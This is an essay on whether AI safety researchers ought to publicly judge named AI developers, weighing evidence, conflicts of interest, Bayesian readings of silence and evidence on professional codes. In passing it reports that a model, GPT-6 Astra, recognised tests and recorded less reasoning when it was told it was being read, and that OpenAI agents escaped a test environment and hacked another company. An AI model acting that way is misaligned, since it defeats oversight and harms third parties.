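Companies have no medical privacy, so anyone who wants AI researchers to refrain from judging them needs other reasons. Supporters of restraint worry about thin evidence, unfair damage to companies, the field's reputation, the loss of developers' cooperation and the motives of critics at competing firms. Opponents answer that the public cannot judge developers unaided and that developers will keep praising themselves. They also doubt that regulators can assess developers adequately, and some believe that anyone who sees a grave danger has a duty to warn. Few people on either side have written out their premises, and several of the arguments look weaker once the premises are stated.

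### Thin evidence

Some people think outsiders should stay quiet because they know too little.

1. *A fair verdict on a developer depends on facts that only the company has.* This is true of verdicts on a company's internal decisions, but anyone could see that Grok 4 had no system card, and any subscriber could test what it refused to do.
2. *Outsiders do not have those facts.* Often they don't. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak said the company had told him, without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI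 defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside researcher, partly through disappearing messages. The three deny breaking any rules. An outsider can fairly say that OpenAI has not explained the breach in public, but has no way to tell who is right.
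3. *Nobody should give a verdict without decisive evidence.* Applied consistently, this would silence admirers and insiders too. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), an episode for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the safety tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. About half the time, the model could tell that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning after a message that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A defender of restraint might reply that everybody should then admit to not knowing. But "the testers could not tell whether this model is safe" is itself a public safety assessment, and a worrying one.

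### Damage from a wrong verdict

A second worry is about what happens when a critic gets it wrong.

1. *Some verdicts will be wrong.* Nobody disputes this.
2. *A wrong verdict harms the developer.* It may lose customers and recruits that it deserved to keep. Large developers can defend themselves, though. The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board on 8 October, and the company answered it the next day. A correction may not reach everyone who saw the accusation, but that is equally true when someone corrects a company's own claims.
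3. *A wrong verdict also misleads a public that trusts experts.* In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Fortune (2026)). He also warned of attacks on critical infrastructure and of biological weapons that could cause extinction. The writer of a passage on Willison's weblog objected that Coxon is not an expert on either and had not explained how such things would happen. Experts "implicitly hold the public's trust", the writer added, so the burden of explaining falls on them.

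The objection to Coxon is a fair criticism of his forecast. It is weaker against his verdict on the two companies, because he had worked at both and did not need to know biology to describe how his colleagues thought about risk.

False reassurance also misleads the public, and it can do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm loses a safe developer money and is somewhat unfair to its staff, but false reassurance about an unsafe developer may lead to harm to people who never chose to deal with it. Since developers have said that their strongest models might help extremists build biological weapons, it seems reasonable to accept some false alarms. How many depends on how often critics are wrong, which nobody seems to have counted.

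### The reputation of the field

The concern for professional integrity behind the Goldwater rule has an equivalent here.

1. *AI researchers share a reputation, so one careless verdict lowers trust in all of them.* This is plausible, though laypeople may distinguish between a professor, a campaigner and an anonymous account better than the premise assumes.
2. *Once researchers judge companies by name, they will take sides.* Some people certainly do. In Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 interview, Holly Elmore, the director of the campaign group PauseAI US, says she called a researcher who had joined Anthropic "a sellout". She adds, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." Her interviewer belongs to her organisation, and even he asked whether this burns bridges with allies for little benefit. But Elmore is a campaigner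 and was judging people's characters. Marks, who called xAI's launch "reckless", said in the same posts that OpenAI and Google had faults of their own, so naming a company does not have to turn a researcher into a partisan.
3. *Silence protects the reputation better than speech.* If a danger that researchers had discussed in private later does harm, the public will ask why they kept quiet. Warnings that name nobody have a different problem, because sceptics dismiss them as marketing for powerful products. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, replies that companies would hardly discourage their own staff from discussing the risks if the warnings were marketing. A researcher who says what a named company did wrong is even harder to mistake for its salesman.

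### Access and cooperation

This argument is mainly for evaluators and others who work with developers.

1. *Evaluators need things that only developers can give them.* These include unreleased models, internal records and staff who answer questions. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. METR investigated, with Korbak as OpenAI's main technical contact. An uninvited outsider could not have done that work.
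2. *Developers will withdraw these things from people who criticise them.* Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Wang summed up the message to remaining staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that many of its researchers already worked with such groups. This is evidence that people fear losing access. It does not show that OpenAI has cut off an evaluator for a critical report, but fear alone can keep people quiet.
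3. *Researchers with access do more good by keeping it than by speaking.* Sometimes they do. An evaluator who persuades a developer to fix a fault has probably achieved more than one who writes an angry post about it. But if evaluators never publish anything unwelcome, the public learns nothing from their access, and the developer can still cite their presence as a sign of good conduct. It could also buy more silence by granting more access, and the best-informed people would then be the quietest.

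Tone can also affect whether developers' staff will engage with critics. After forum comments compared AI staff with Nazi officials, one alignment researcher at OpenAI did not want to deal with people who made such comparisons. The researcher was reacting to abuse, which a critic can leave out without giving up the criticism. Most of the argument for refraining doesn't apply to people who have no access to lose, such as the anonymous tester of Grok 4, who had only a subscription.

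### Critics at competing companies

Barak's hesitation about posting on Grok came from a narrower argument, which concerns the speaker's employer.

1. *People who work for one developer gain when the public thinks badly of another.* Their company may win customers, and any shares they own may rise. The gain is not certain, because a scandal at one developer can damage trust in all of them.
2. *People with something to gain judge less fairly.* Most people accept this about auditors and doctors, and there is no obvious reason why AI researchers would be exempt.
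3. *They should therefore leave the judging to others.* This does not follow if readers know about the interest and can allow for it. Barak disclosed his at once, and a missing system card is missing whoever points it out. His interest matters more for a phrase such as "completely irresponsible", where readers have to rely on his sense of proportion.

If everyone who works for a competing developer kept quiet, the discussion would lose many of the people best able to understand a safety report. Former staff could partly replace them. Coxon, for example, condemned both of his employers, which is hard to explain as loyalty to either.

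Still, criticising one's own employer does not make someone an impartial judge, as the Polish technology site Spider's Web points out in *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). An employee may misjudge the risk, miss the business context, or disagree with a lawful decision. The article favours neither silencing employees nor turning every internal dispute into a public leak.

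### A public that cannot judge alone

The case for speaking starts from what laypeople need.

1. *The public has to make decisions about developers.* People choose which products to use and where to work, and they vote for politicians who will regulate the industry or leave it alone.
2. *Most people cannot interpret the evidence themselves.* The Astra tests are a good example. If a model recognises tests, its good behaviour in them says less about how it will behave elsewhere. A layperson reading a page of favourable results might never think of that.
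3. *Researchers can help, and sometimes nobody else can.* A Google DeepMind employee said that the public "deserves to know" and that speaking out is often "the only way that people find out about the harms" (NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*).

A supporter of the findings-only rule would say that researchers can explain the evidence and leave the verdict to the reader. That works when the meaning of a finding is obvious. It works less well for the Astra tests, because the reader also wants to know whether a careful company would have released the model, and a researcher who has seen many such tests is better able to judge that. Experts will disagree about the answer, which is awkward, but a reader who hears three different verdicts learns that the matter is unsettled.

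### Developers' praise of themselves

A restraint norm binds researchers and leaves company publicity alone.

1. *Developers tell the public that they take safety seriously.* OpenAI's statement about the dismissals said that it had always encouraged staff to raise safety concerns "and always will". Google says that it encourages open discussion of safety.
2. *Researchers' silence does not make developers any quieter.* Even a norm as broad as the Goldwater rule, which covers favourable comment too, would not bind a company's press office.
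3. *So silence tilts the public record towards the developers.* The obvious objection is that readers know advertising when they see it and discount it. But they may not discount the silence of independent experts in the same way. Someone who assumes that an expert would have spoken up if anything were badly wrong will take the lack of criticism as good news.

An invented example shows how large that mistake can be. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer is unsafe. Three researchers study it independently, and each warns publicly with probability 0.6 if the developer is unsafe and 0.1 if it is safe.

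If the developer is unsafe, the chance that all three stay silent is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. If it is safe, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The reader started with even odds, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a developer with three silent observers is unsafe is

0.064 / (0.064 + 0.729) ≈ 0.08.

Silence should reassure this reader, because an unsafe developer would probably have drawn at least one warning.

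Now suppose a restraint norm cuts both speaking rates tenfold, to 0.06 and 0.01. The chances that all three stay silent become 0.94³ ≈ 0.831 and 0.99³ ≈ 0.970, and the probability that the developer is unsafe is

0.831 / (0.831 + 0.970) ≈ 0.46.

Readers can now learn almost nothing from silence. A reader who knows about the norm keeps their estimate close to 50 percent, while one who doesn't know still lowers theirs to 8 percent and is falsely reassured. This mistake would be common, since under the norm all three researchers stay silent about 90 percent of the time.

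The norm also distorts how readers interpret a lone critic. If one researcher speaks and two stay silent, a reader unaware of the norm puts the probability at 54 percent, because the two silences nearly cancel the warning. Given the norm, the correct probability is 84 percent.

A defender of restraint could fairly object that the example assumes a norm that deters good warnings as much as bad ones. If a norm cut the probability of a false alarm from 0.1 to 0.01 but that of a true warning only from 0.6 to 0.5, silence would still be informative and warnings would be far more credible.

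| Chance that each researcher speaks | "Unsafe" if all are silent | "Unsafe" if one speaks |
|---|---|---|
| No norm: 0.6 if unsafe, 0.1 if safe | 8% | 54% |
| Norm that deters everyone: 0.06 and 0.01 | 46% | 84% |
| Norm that mainly deters false alarms: 0.5 and 0.01 | 11% | 93% |

A norm of careful checking might work like the last row, and a norm of silence works like the middle one.

The result also depends on assuming that the researchers act independently, though they read the same reports, talk to one another and may fear the same company. If all three always act alike, their silence is no more informative than one researcher's, and the probability falls only to 31 percent without the norm (0.4 divided by 0.4 + 0.9) and to 49 percent with it. If they act alike half the time and independently the other half, it falls to 22 percent without the norm. Even where no norm exists, then, anyone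 who treats the three silences as independent evidence will be too reassured.

The same discount applies to warnings that come together. In the example, three independent warnings raise the probability above 99 percent, while warnings from three researchers who always act alike raise it only to 86 percent. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed his claim, and Marks and another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, echoed it (Fortune (2026)). The three work for one company and had presumably seen much of the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than three separate investigations would.

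A developer can also silence its critics. If unsafe developers were better at this, each critic might have a 0.06 probability of speaking about an unsafe developer but still a 0.1 probability of speaking about a safe one. Silence would then slightly raise the probability that a developer is unsafe, to 53 percent.

Readers often cannot tell which of these situations they are in. Zvi says that current staff avoid talking about extinction risk mostly because of cultural pressure and sometimes because they lack permission. Some of Google DeepMind's British staff had contracts that barred them for life from criticising the company. The clause drew attention only in October 2026, when two people who had resigned described it (IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*). Until then, anyone reassured by those employees' silence was making the unaware reader's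 mistake.

### Weak regulators and public pressure

Restraint would cost less if somebody else had the power to judge developers.

1. *A regulator with enough power and information could do most of the judging.* It could demand internal records, which no outside researcher can.
2. *Regulators lack the power.* Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), describes the obstacles in the United States. After the November 2026 elections the Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An AI law still needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 there and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. Wiblin thinks measures such as whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports might win majorities that large, so the premise may become less true.
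3. *They lack the information.* Companies build the models, run much of the testing and know the most about the results, as Spider's Web notes. Compulsory incident reports would help here.
4. *Public criticism can do some of the work in the meantime.* This is the least obvious premise, because criticism has no legal force.

Wiblin defends the last premise in another 80,000 Hours episode, from November 2026, about holding AI companies to account. He wants staff to object loudly inside their companies and sometimes to resign and speak out. He wants journalists to dig up what companies hide, experts to explain what was wrong with it, and campaigners to make sure people hear about it. He thinks this works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep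 talent. He also thinks events are moving so fast that there will often be no time to wait for legislation.

Wiblin's main example is a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted and was quietly showing around. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. It would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that no less restrictive measure would work, and an order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin thinks it was also meant to take away the states' power to halt a dangerous model, though he concedes that the leaked text does not connect that clause to the rest. He also grants that Anthropic has reason not to trust the current administration with wide powers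 over the company.

After heavy criticism online, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law. Wiblin does not think the promised changes go far enough. Still, if Anthropic keeps its word, public pressure got a concession within weeks. The criticism was easy to check because it was about the wording of a document, but it depended on somebody leaking that document. The example supports naming companies more than it supports overall verdicts on them, because the criticism was about a specific proposal.

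Wiblin's discussion of the OpenAI dismissals carries more risk. He called the reasons the company gave the three researchers weak and probably a pretext, then described later reporting that traced the dismissals to a leak investigation, and acknowledged what remained unclear. A hastier critic could easily have accused OpenAI of punishing dissent without mentioning the possible leak.

A harsher view appeared on AI safety forums in September 2026. On this view, safety researchers still treat developers as partners acting in good faith, partly because so many researchers have friends at these companies, and the stakes are now too high for such leniency. Its proponents would give developers no credit for essays and reports that promise to do better. They would treat a developer more mildly only if it gave up something valuable to it, such as the right to approve what outside evaluators publish.

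Supporters of public criticism acknowledge that it tends to fall on the companies that reveal the most, because outsiders can criticise only what they can see. This gives those companies a reason to reveal less. Employees who expect the public to shame them may also be less willing to report misconduct. Critics could reduce the disclosure problem by treating failure to publish a safety report as worse than publishing a bad one, much as Barak did with Grok 4.

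### A duty to warn

The arguments so far would at most make speaking useful. Some people think it is also obligatory.

1. *Someone who knows of a grave danger to others should warn them, at least if the warning costs little.* The condition matters, because for AI staff the cost can be very high. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and risked nearly $2 million in shares (AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*). A person who gives up that much has probably done more than duty requires.
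2. *Some researchers know of such a danger.* Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and says that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. The first claim is a forecast that many informed people reject, so "know" is too strong. The second concerns his own employer's plans in his own field, and he is well placed to make it.
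3. *Telling the company or the authorities is not enough.* In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn". The letter, as LawAI quotes it, called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks are not yet regulated. Google says that staff can take concerns to senior leaders. The former employee who wrote *Why I left Google DeepMind* tried that before the company signed a military contract, with a 25-page proposal for limits on how the customer could use its AI. Its chief executive passed the proposal to senior policy staff, and nothing came of it. One failure does not show that internal channels never work, but a person who has tried them has a better claim to go public.
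4. *A useful warning has to name the developer.* Someone who thinks the whole industry is dangerous can say so without naming anyone. But Coxon's complaints about his two employers were different. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas those at Anthropic understood the risks and were caught in a race. The first problem might call for new leadership or training and the second for rules that bind every competitor, and a warning about "leading developers" would have blurred them together.

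If the duty exists, it applies most strongly to people who know something specific, have tried to raise it internally and can bear the consequences of speaking, and hardly at all to an outsider with a general sense of alarm.

### Whether staff should declare their views

Many people join AI developers hoping to make them safer, while privately thinking that the race between developers could kill everyone and that a ban would be better. In a related debate in 2025, safety researchers argued online about whether these people should say so publicly. The side in favor said they would not have to resign and could keep trying to help their company win the race, as long as they made clear that they would rather everyone stopped.

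A researcher who says "I wish we would all stop" implies that their own employer is taking part in something dangerous. They therefore face many of the same pressures as someone who assesses a named developer, even though they haven't assessed one.

Those in favour of speaking out relied mainly on an argument about what they called common knowledge. An international agreement, they argued, needs each side to believe that others would support it, and if staff who would support it keep quiet, politicians conclude that the experts do not want an agreement. They also suspected that people who join a developer to push for safety and stay silent may drift from that aim through a series of small compromises. A public statement at the start would make that drift harder to hide. Finally, they doubted that outsiders could tell whether a silent employee was there to improve safety or for the salary.

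The staff who defended discretion replied that a public statement by a little-known researcher would probably go unnoticed. If people did notice it, they argued, the company's leaders might come to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. They also said a memo to colleagues might change more minds with fewer drawbacks. Some thought a ban was politically hopeless, or that calling for a pause too early would waste support that researchers will need when the evidence is stronger. A few pointed out that colleagues may be silent simply because they disagree.

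Some researchers may stay silent because they disagree with the critics, which would weaken the charge that silence is cowardice. In the same debate, one OpenAI researcher rejected a ban but defended a colleague's right to call for one, and another was happy to work on making models more capable because he thought extinction unlikely in the next few decades. Neither was hiding a fear of the race. Several other employees immediately said they supported some kind of ban or slowdown, so the pressure to stay quiet was evidently not overwhelming at every company.

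One defender of discretion suggested that audiences should always assume a company's employee is not speaking fully freely, as they would in any other industry. If everyone did this, they would be like the informed reader in the calculation above, who knows about the norm and learns little from silence, and the problem would be solved. But he also admitted that a listener might draw the wrong conclusions from one of his own podcast interviews, and a politician with an hour to spend on AI is likely to make the same mistake.

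The advocates of speaking out also wanted their community to praise employees who took a public stance and to doubt the motives of those who did not. One critic called this a threat. The advocates compared it to the disapproving looks people get for taking all the pizza at a conference. Another participant feared that if the norm caught on, peer pressure would push people to make statements more extreme than their real views. If researchers had to sound alarmed, the public would learn as little from their alarm as it learns from their silence under a norm of restraint.

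## What professional codes do without penalties

The people who wanted AI staff to declare their views could enforce that norm only through praise and suspicion. Many written codes have little more behind them. Even the American Psychiatric Association, which can expel members, is not publicly known to have punished anyone under the Goldwater rule. A code on judging AI developers would probably also start without a tribunal, so its effect would depend on whether researchers followed it voluntarily.

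### Ideals, guidance and discipline

Some parts of a professional code state ideals. IEEE members commit to putting public safety first, but a panel would struggle to decide whether a particular engineer had done so. Other parts guide decisions. ACM describes its code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" and expects members to weigh several principles in a single case. A third kind of clause provides a basis for discipline because it is precise enough for a panel to tell whether someone broke it. The Goldwater rule, for example, requires both an examination and permission.

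Most codes mix the three. The ACM code opens with general principles and ends with a section on compliance. The preamble to the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* defends the mixture, arguing that details without aspirations become "legalistic and tedious" and aspirations without details become "high sounding but empty".

A norm of restraint could take any of these forms. "Speak responsibly about other companies" would be an ideal, and almost everyone who has criticised a developer would claim to meet it. "Before you judge a developer, consider what you have seen and what you stand to gain" would be guidance. "Do not publish an overall verdict on a developer you have not examined" could be a basis for discipline, once someone had defined what counts as an examination.

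### Why people might comply

The simplest reason to follow a code is that you agree with it. Students may learn it in training and come to see following it as part of being a psychiatrist or an engineer. This takes years, and AI researchers have no common training or licence through which it could happen. They come from computer science, physics, philosophy and other fields, and some have no degree in any of these.

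Colleagues can also disapprove of a breach. Barak seems to have felt this pressure when he opened his criticism of xAI by admitting that he worked for a competitor. Disapproval works best when people agree on what counts as a breach, and one reason to write a norm down is to help them agree.

When hiring and promoting, employers can favour people who follow a professional code. Many AI safety researchers work for developers or hope to, and developers have a reason to prefer staff who do not criticise developers in public. A code that called for restraint would let them describe that preference as a professional standard.

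Finally, a code can give someone a reason to refuse an order. "My profession forbids it" is easier to say to a manager than "I don't want to", because it makes the refusal look less like a personal dispute. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) lists this among the benefits of having a code. The paper also describes a case where a code might have helped. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that cut pollution only when it detected an official test. Some of its engineers objected to management but did not go to the authorities. Even with a code to cite, engineers in that position would still need courage.

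Different codes would help researchers refuse different requests from their employers. A researcher asked for a flattering safety report could cite the ACM's call for objective and credible evaluations, and one asked to attack a rival could cite a rule against judging competitors. But a researcher who had seen something alarming could also use that rule as an excuse to stay silent and avoid trouble.

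The last case suggests that restraint differs from most requirements in ethics codes, which usually make people give something up, such as a bribe, a shortcut or a sale. Most researchers lose no money or career prospects by holding back, since silence is already the safer choice. Restraint is hard mainly for people who badly want to warn the public. A restraint norm could therefore hold without penalties, while a duty to speak, which requires people to risk their jobs, might fail without strong support. Nearly all the evidence below concerns people who gain by breaking the rule, whereas most researchers would not gain by breaking a restraint norm.

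### Does reading a code change decisions?

McNamara and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version of it and linked to the full text.

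Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, seven of them based on questions from a forum for programmers. In one, the developer could either copy data to a personal drive to work on it at home or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have copied the data, as would six of the 56 who had not. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any situation, among either students or professionals. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that he still thought it admirable of ACM to maintain a code, but that the team had been "unable to find any effect" on developers' decisions.

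This is weaker evidence against codes than it seems, partly because the samples were small. The situation closest to this report's subject concerned a developer's responsibility to report a problem. Of the professionals who saw the code, 35 of 49 (71 percent) chose the first of the two actions offered, compared with 33 of 56 (59 percent) of those who did not. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for that 12-point gap, calculated from the published counts, runs from about −6 to +31 points, so the code may have had no effect or may have changed the choice of a quarter of the professionals.

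The comparison group also received an ethical message, so the experiment measured what the ACM text adds to a general appeal to ethics. About half of the professionals had not been familiar with ACM before the study and read its code only once, so for them the experiment could not capture any slower effects of training and peer pressure. Participants also reported only what they would do in imaginary situations. McNamara and colleagues cite eight earlier studies of simulated decisions in other fields, six of which found fewer unethical choices when a code was present.

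The study also examined whether people who know about a scandal decide differently. Another situation resembled the Volkswagen case, and 19 of the students mentioned that scandal afterwards. None of those 19 had been willing to write the cheating software, and students who did not mention the scandal were more likely to be willing (p = 0.013). Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, so knowing about the scandal may not have caused the difference. But it is possible that a profession teaches more by retelling its disasters than by circulating its principles. Naming the psychiatrists' rule after Goldwater, for example, has probably helped them remember it.

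### What an oath adds

An oath requires a person to make a promise, not just read. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, ran by far the largest test of oaths, with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their earnings and paid a 35 percent "tax" on the reported amount, which went to the Red Cross. They could lie without consequences. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 21 oaths or to none, and measured tax compliance, the share of true income each person reported.

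Average compliance was 82.3 percent without an oath and 86.2 percent across all the oaths. The proportion of people who lied fell from 31 percent to about 25. The difference in average compliance was small, with a Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals) of 0.09. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 a small effect. The effect varied widely with the wording of the oath.

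| What participants declared | Average tax compliance | People who misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| They would give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same, sworn upon their honour | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| They were honest people, and so would be honest | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| They understood that misreporting was forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| They would be honest when reporting their income from the task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

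The most effective oath named the exact act in which people might cheat. Zickfeld and colleagues put its effect at 8.5 percentage points, or 7.4 after correcting for the fact that luck usually inflates the top result among many. Appeals to honour, character and the trust of fellow citizens did little. Ten of the 21 oaths beat having no oath, but none was reliably better than the plainest one after a correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is suggestive at best. The study was published as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*.

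Oaths had a modest effect in most other experiments too. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which combines several studies, reports a *d* of 0.13 in favour of the oath, though in one of the studies people who took it lied more. A promise to another individual made no difference. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes a game in which one player sends another a message that may be false. Among future managers, 56 percent of messages were dishonest without an oath and 41 percent with one, a difference just short of statistical significance. The oath worked much better against lies that hurt the other player than against lies that benefited both. A flattering safety report benefits both its author and the developer, while harming the public, which has no part in the exchange.

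Merely reminding people of morality seems to have no effect. In an experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, people recalled either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, and then had a chance to cheat by overstating how many puzzles they had solved. Those who recalled the Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer puzzles, a *d* of 0.48. *Registered replication report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, by Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), covers 25 repetitions of the experiment with 5,786 people, all following a plan fixed in advance. In the main analysis, which used 4,674 of them, the Commandments group claimed 0.11 more puzzles, a difference well within chance. Much of the older literature on reminders rests on small samples, so anyone designing a code should be wary of it.

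Honesty oaths have had poorer results outside the laboratory. Zickfeld and colleagues cite field trials on tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud that found mixed effects or none. Young (2025) points out in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* that British taxpayers already tick a box declaring that their return is honest. Evasion still costs the government an estimated £5 billion a year.

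The oath experiments hint that a specific promise would work better for AI researchers than a general one. "I will state my employer and what I have tested whenever I assess a developer" resembles the oaths that worked, unlike "I will speak responsibly." But the experiments lasted only minutes and had an obvious right answer. A promise of honesty will not help a researcher who honestly misjudges whether "reckless" is a fair description of a competitor's launch.

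### The chemical industry's experiment

Responsible Care, a programme run by the US chemical industry, provides much better evidence of how codes work over years. The Chemical Manufacturers Association set it up in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and the industry's reputation fell sharply. The proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry dropped from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

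King and Lenox (2000) studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* because it had almost no penalties. The association could expel a firm but never had, and a board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Supporters thought informal pressure would be enough. They expected that a poor record would embarrass chief executives at closed meetings, that managers would absorb new values, and that the better firms would teach the worse ones. Sceptics expected firms to join to improve their reputations and then do little.

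King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry:

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

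A plant with a positive score was dirtier than others of its size and type. Without this step, a large clean plant would look worse than a small filthy one.

Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen steady progress and might have credited the code. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

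Later studies found mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for firms choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list their result, along with King and Lenox's, among those that make such programmes look counterproductive, but also cite studies of other voluntary schemes that reduced pollution. Accidents seem to be different, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found fewer of them at participating firms' plants. One possible explanation is that the codes worked where members already had a reason to follow them, because an explosion is expensive for the firm that has it, while a slow leak into a river mostly harms other people.

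In 2005 the programme made outside certification compulsory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents on average. Certification may still have had some effect, since serious accidents are rare and hard to study. But the result is a reason not to assume that auditing will make up for a weak code, because an auditor who checks that a firm has the right procedures may learn little about what they achieve.

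King later argued, on a Tuck School of Business page titled *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes combine impartial checks with outside force, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation. His paper with Lenox gives the example of American nuclear power companies, which run their own safety institute, backed by a government regulator that can close a plant. The institute twice passed its assessment of a company to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not be the only reason the programme worked.

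How much of this applies to researchers is debatable. A chemical firm has shareholders and a plant that is expensive to clean, while a researcher can mostly comply by keeping quiet or choosing words carefully. Nash observes that trade associations tend to adopt environmental codes when the public thinks an industry is unsafe or cannot control itself. King and Lenox add the more troubling point that chemical firms shared a reputation, which an association can protect by changing what people believe instead of what its members do. For AI companies, a norm against public criticism would be an unusually direct way to do that, because it would immediately make the industry look safer without anyone testing a model.

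The firms with the most to hide also gained the most from Responsible Care's good name. This suggests that conscientious researchers would probably comply with an unenforced norm of restraint, while careless ones would go on posting. The public would then hear fewer of the warnings most worth hearing, and the field's reputation for judgement, which the norm was meant to protect, would depend on the careless researchers.

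### Engineers who criticise engineers

Engineering has more permissive rules than psychiatry on when its members may criticise one another. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US body for licensed engineers, has a code of ethics that allows members to express technical opinions in public if they know the facts and are competent in the subject. Their public statements must be objective and truthful. An engineer who speaks for an interested party must name that party and disclose any interest of their own.

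Under another clause, engineers must not injure the reputation, prospects or employment of other engineers "maliciously or falsely". If they believe a colleague has acted unethically or illegally, they should take the information to the proper authority. Engineers in private practice also should not review a colleague's work for the same client without that colleague's knowledge, unless the colleague has left the job.

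Barak's posts about Grok 4 would probably have met the engineers' code. He knew the subject, relied on facts that others could check and disclosed that he worked for a competitor. The code requires engineers to disclose a rivalry, whereas the competitor rule would have kept him silent. The disclosure clause would also apply to people who defend a company, so Hendrycks would have had to mention his role at xAI when he said that the company had tested its model. The clause would have treated the two men equally, which most versions of the restraint norm do not.

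The clause against malicious injury protects other engineers, and extending it to companies would change its purpose. A bridge designer may never work again after a colleague's false accusation, whereas a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars has lawyers, a press office and many users. The clause would fit better if a researcher accused a named person on a developer's safety team.

The duty to report to the proper authority is harder to adapt to AI. American states license engineers and can revoke their licences, so engineers have a body to report to. No board licenses AI researchers. If an AI code copied the duty without creating an authority, a researcher with a serious complaint would have no one to report it to, and the clause would in effect silence them.

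### What AI companies promised

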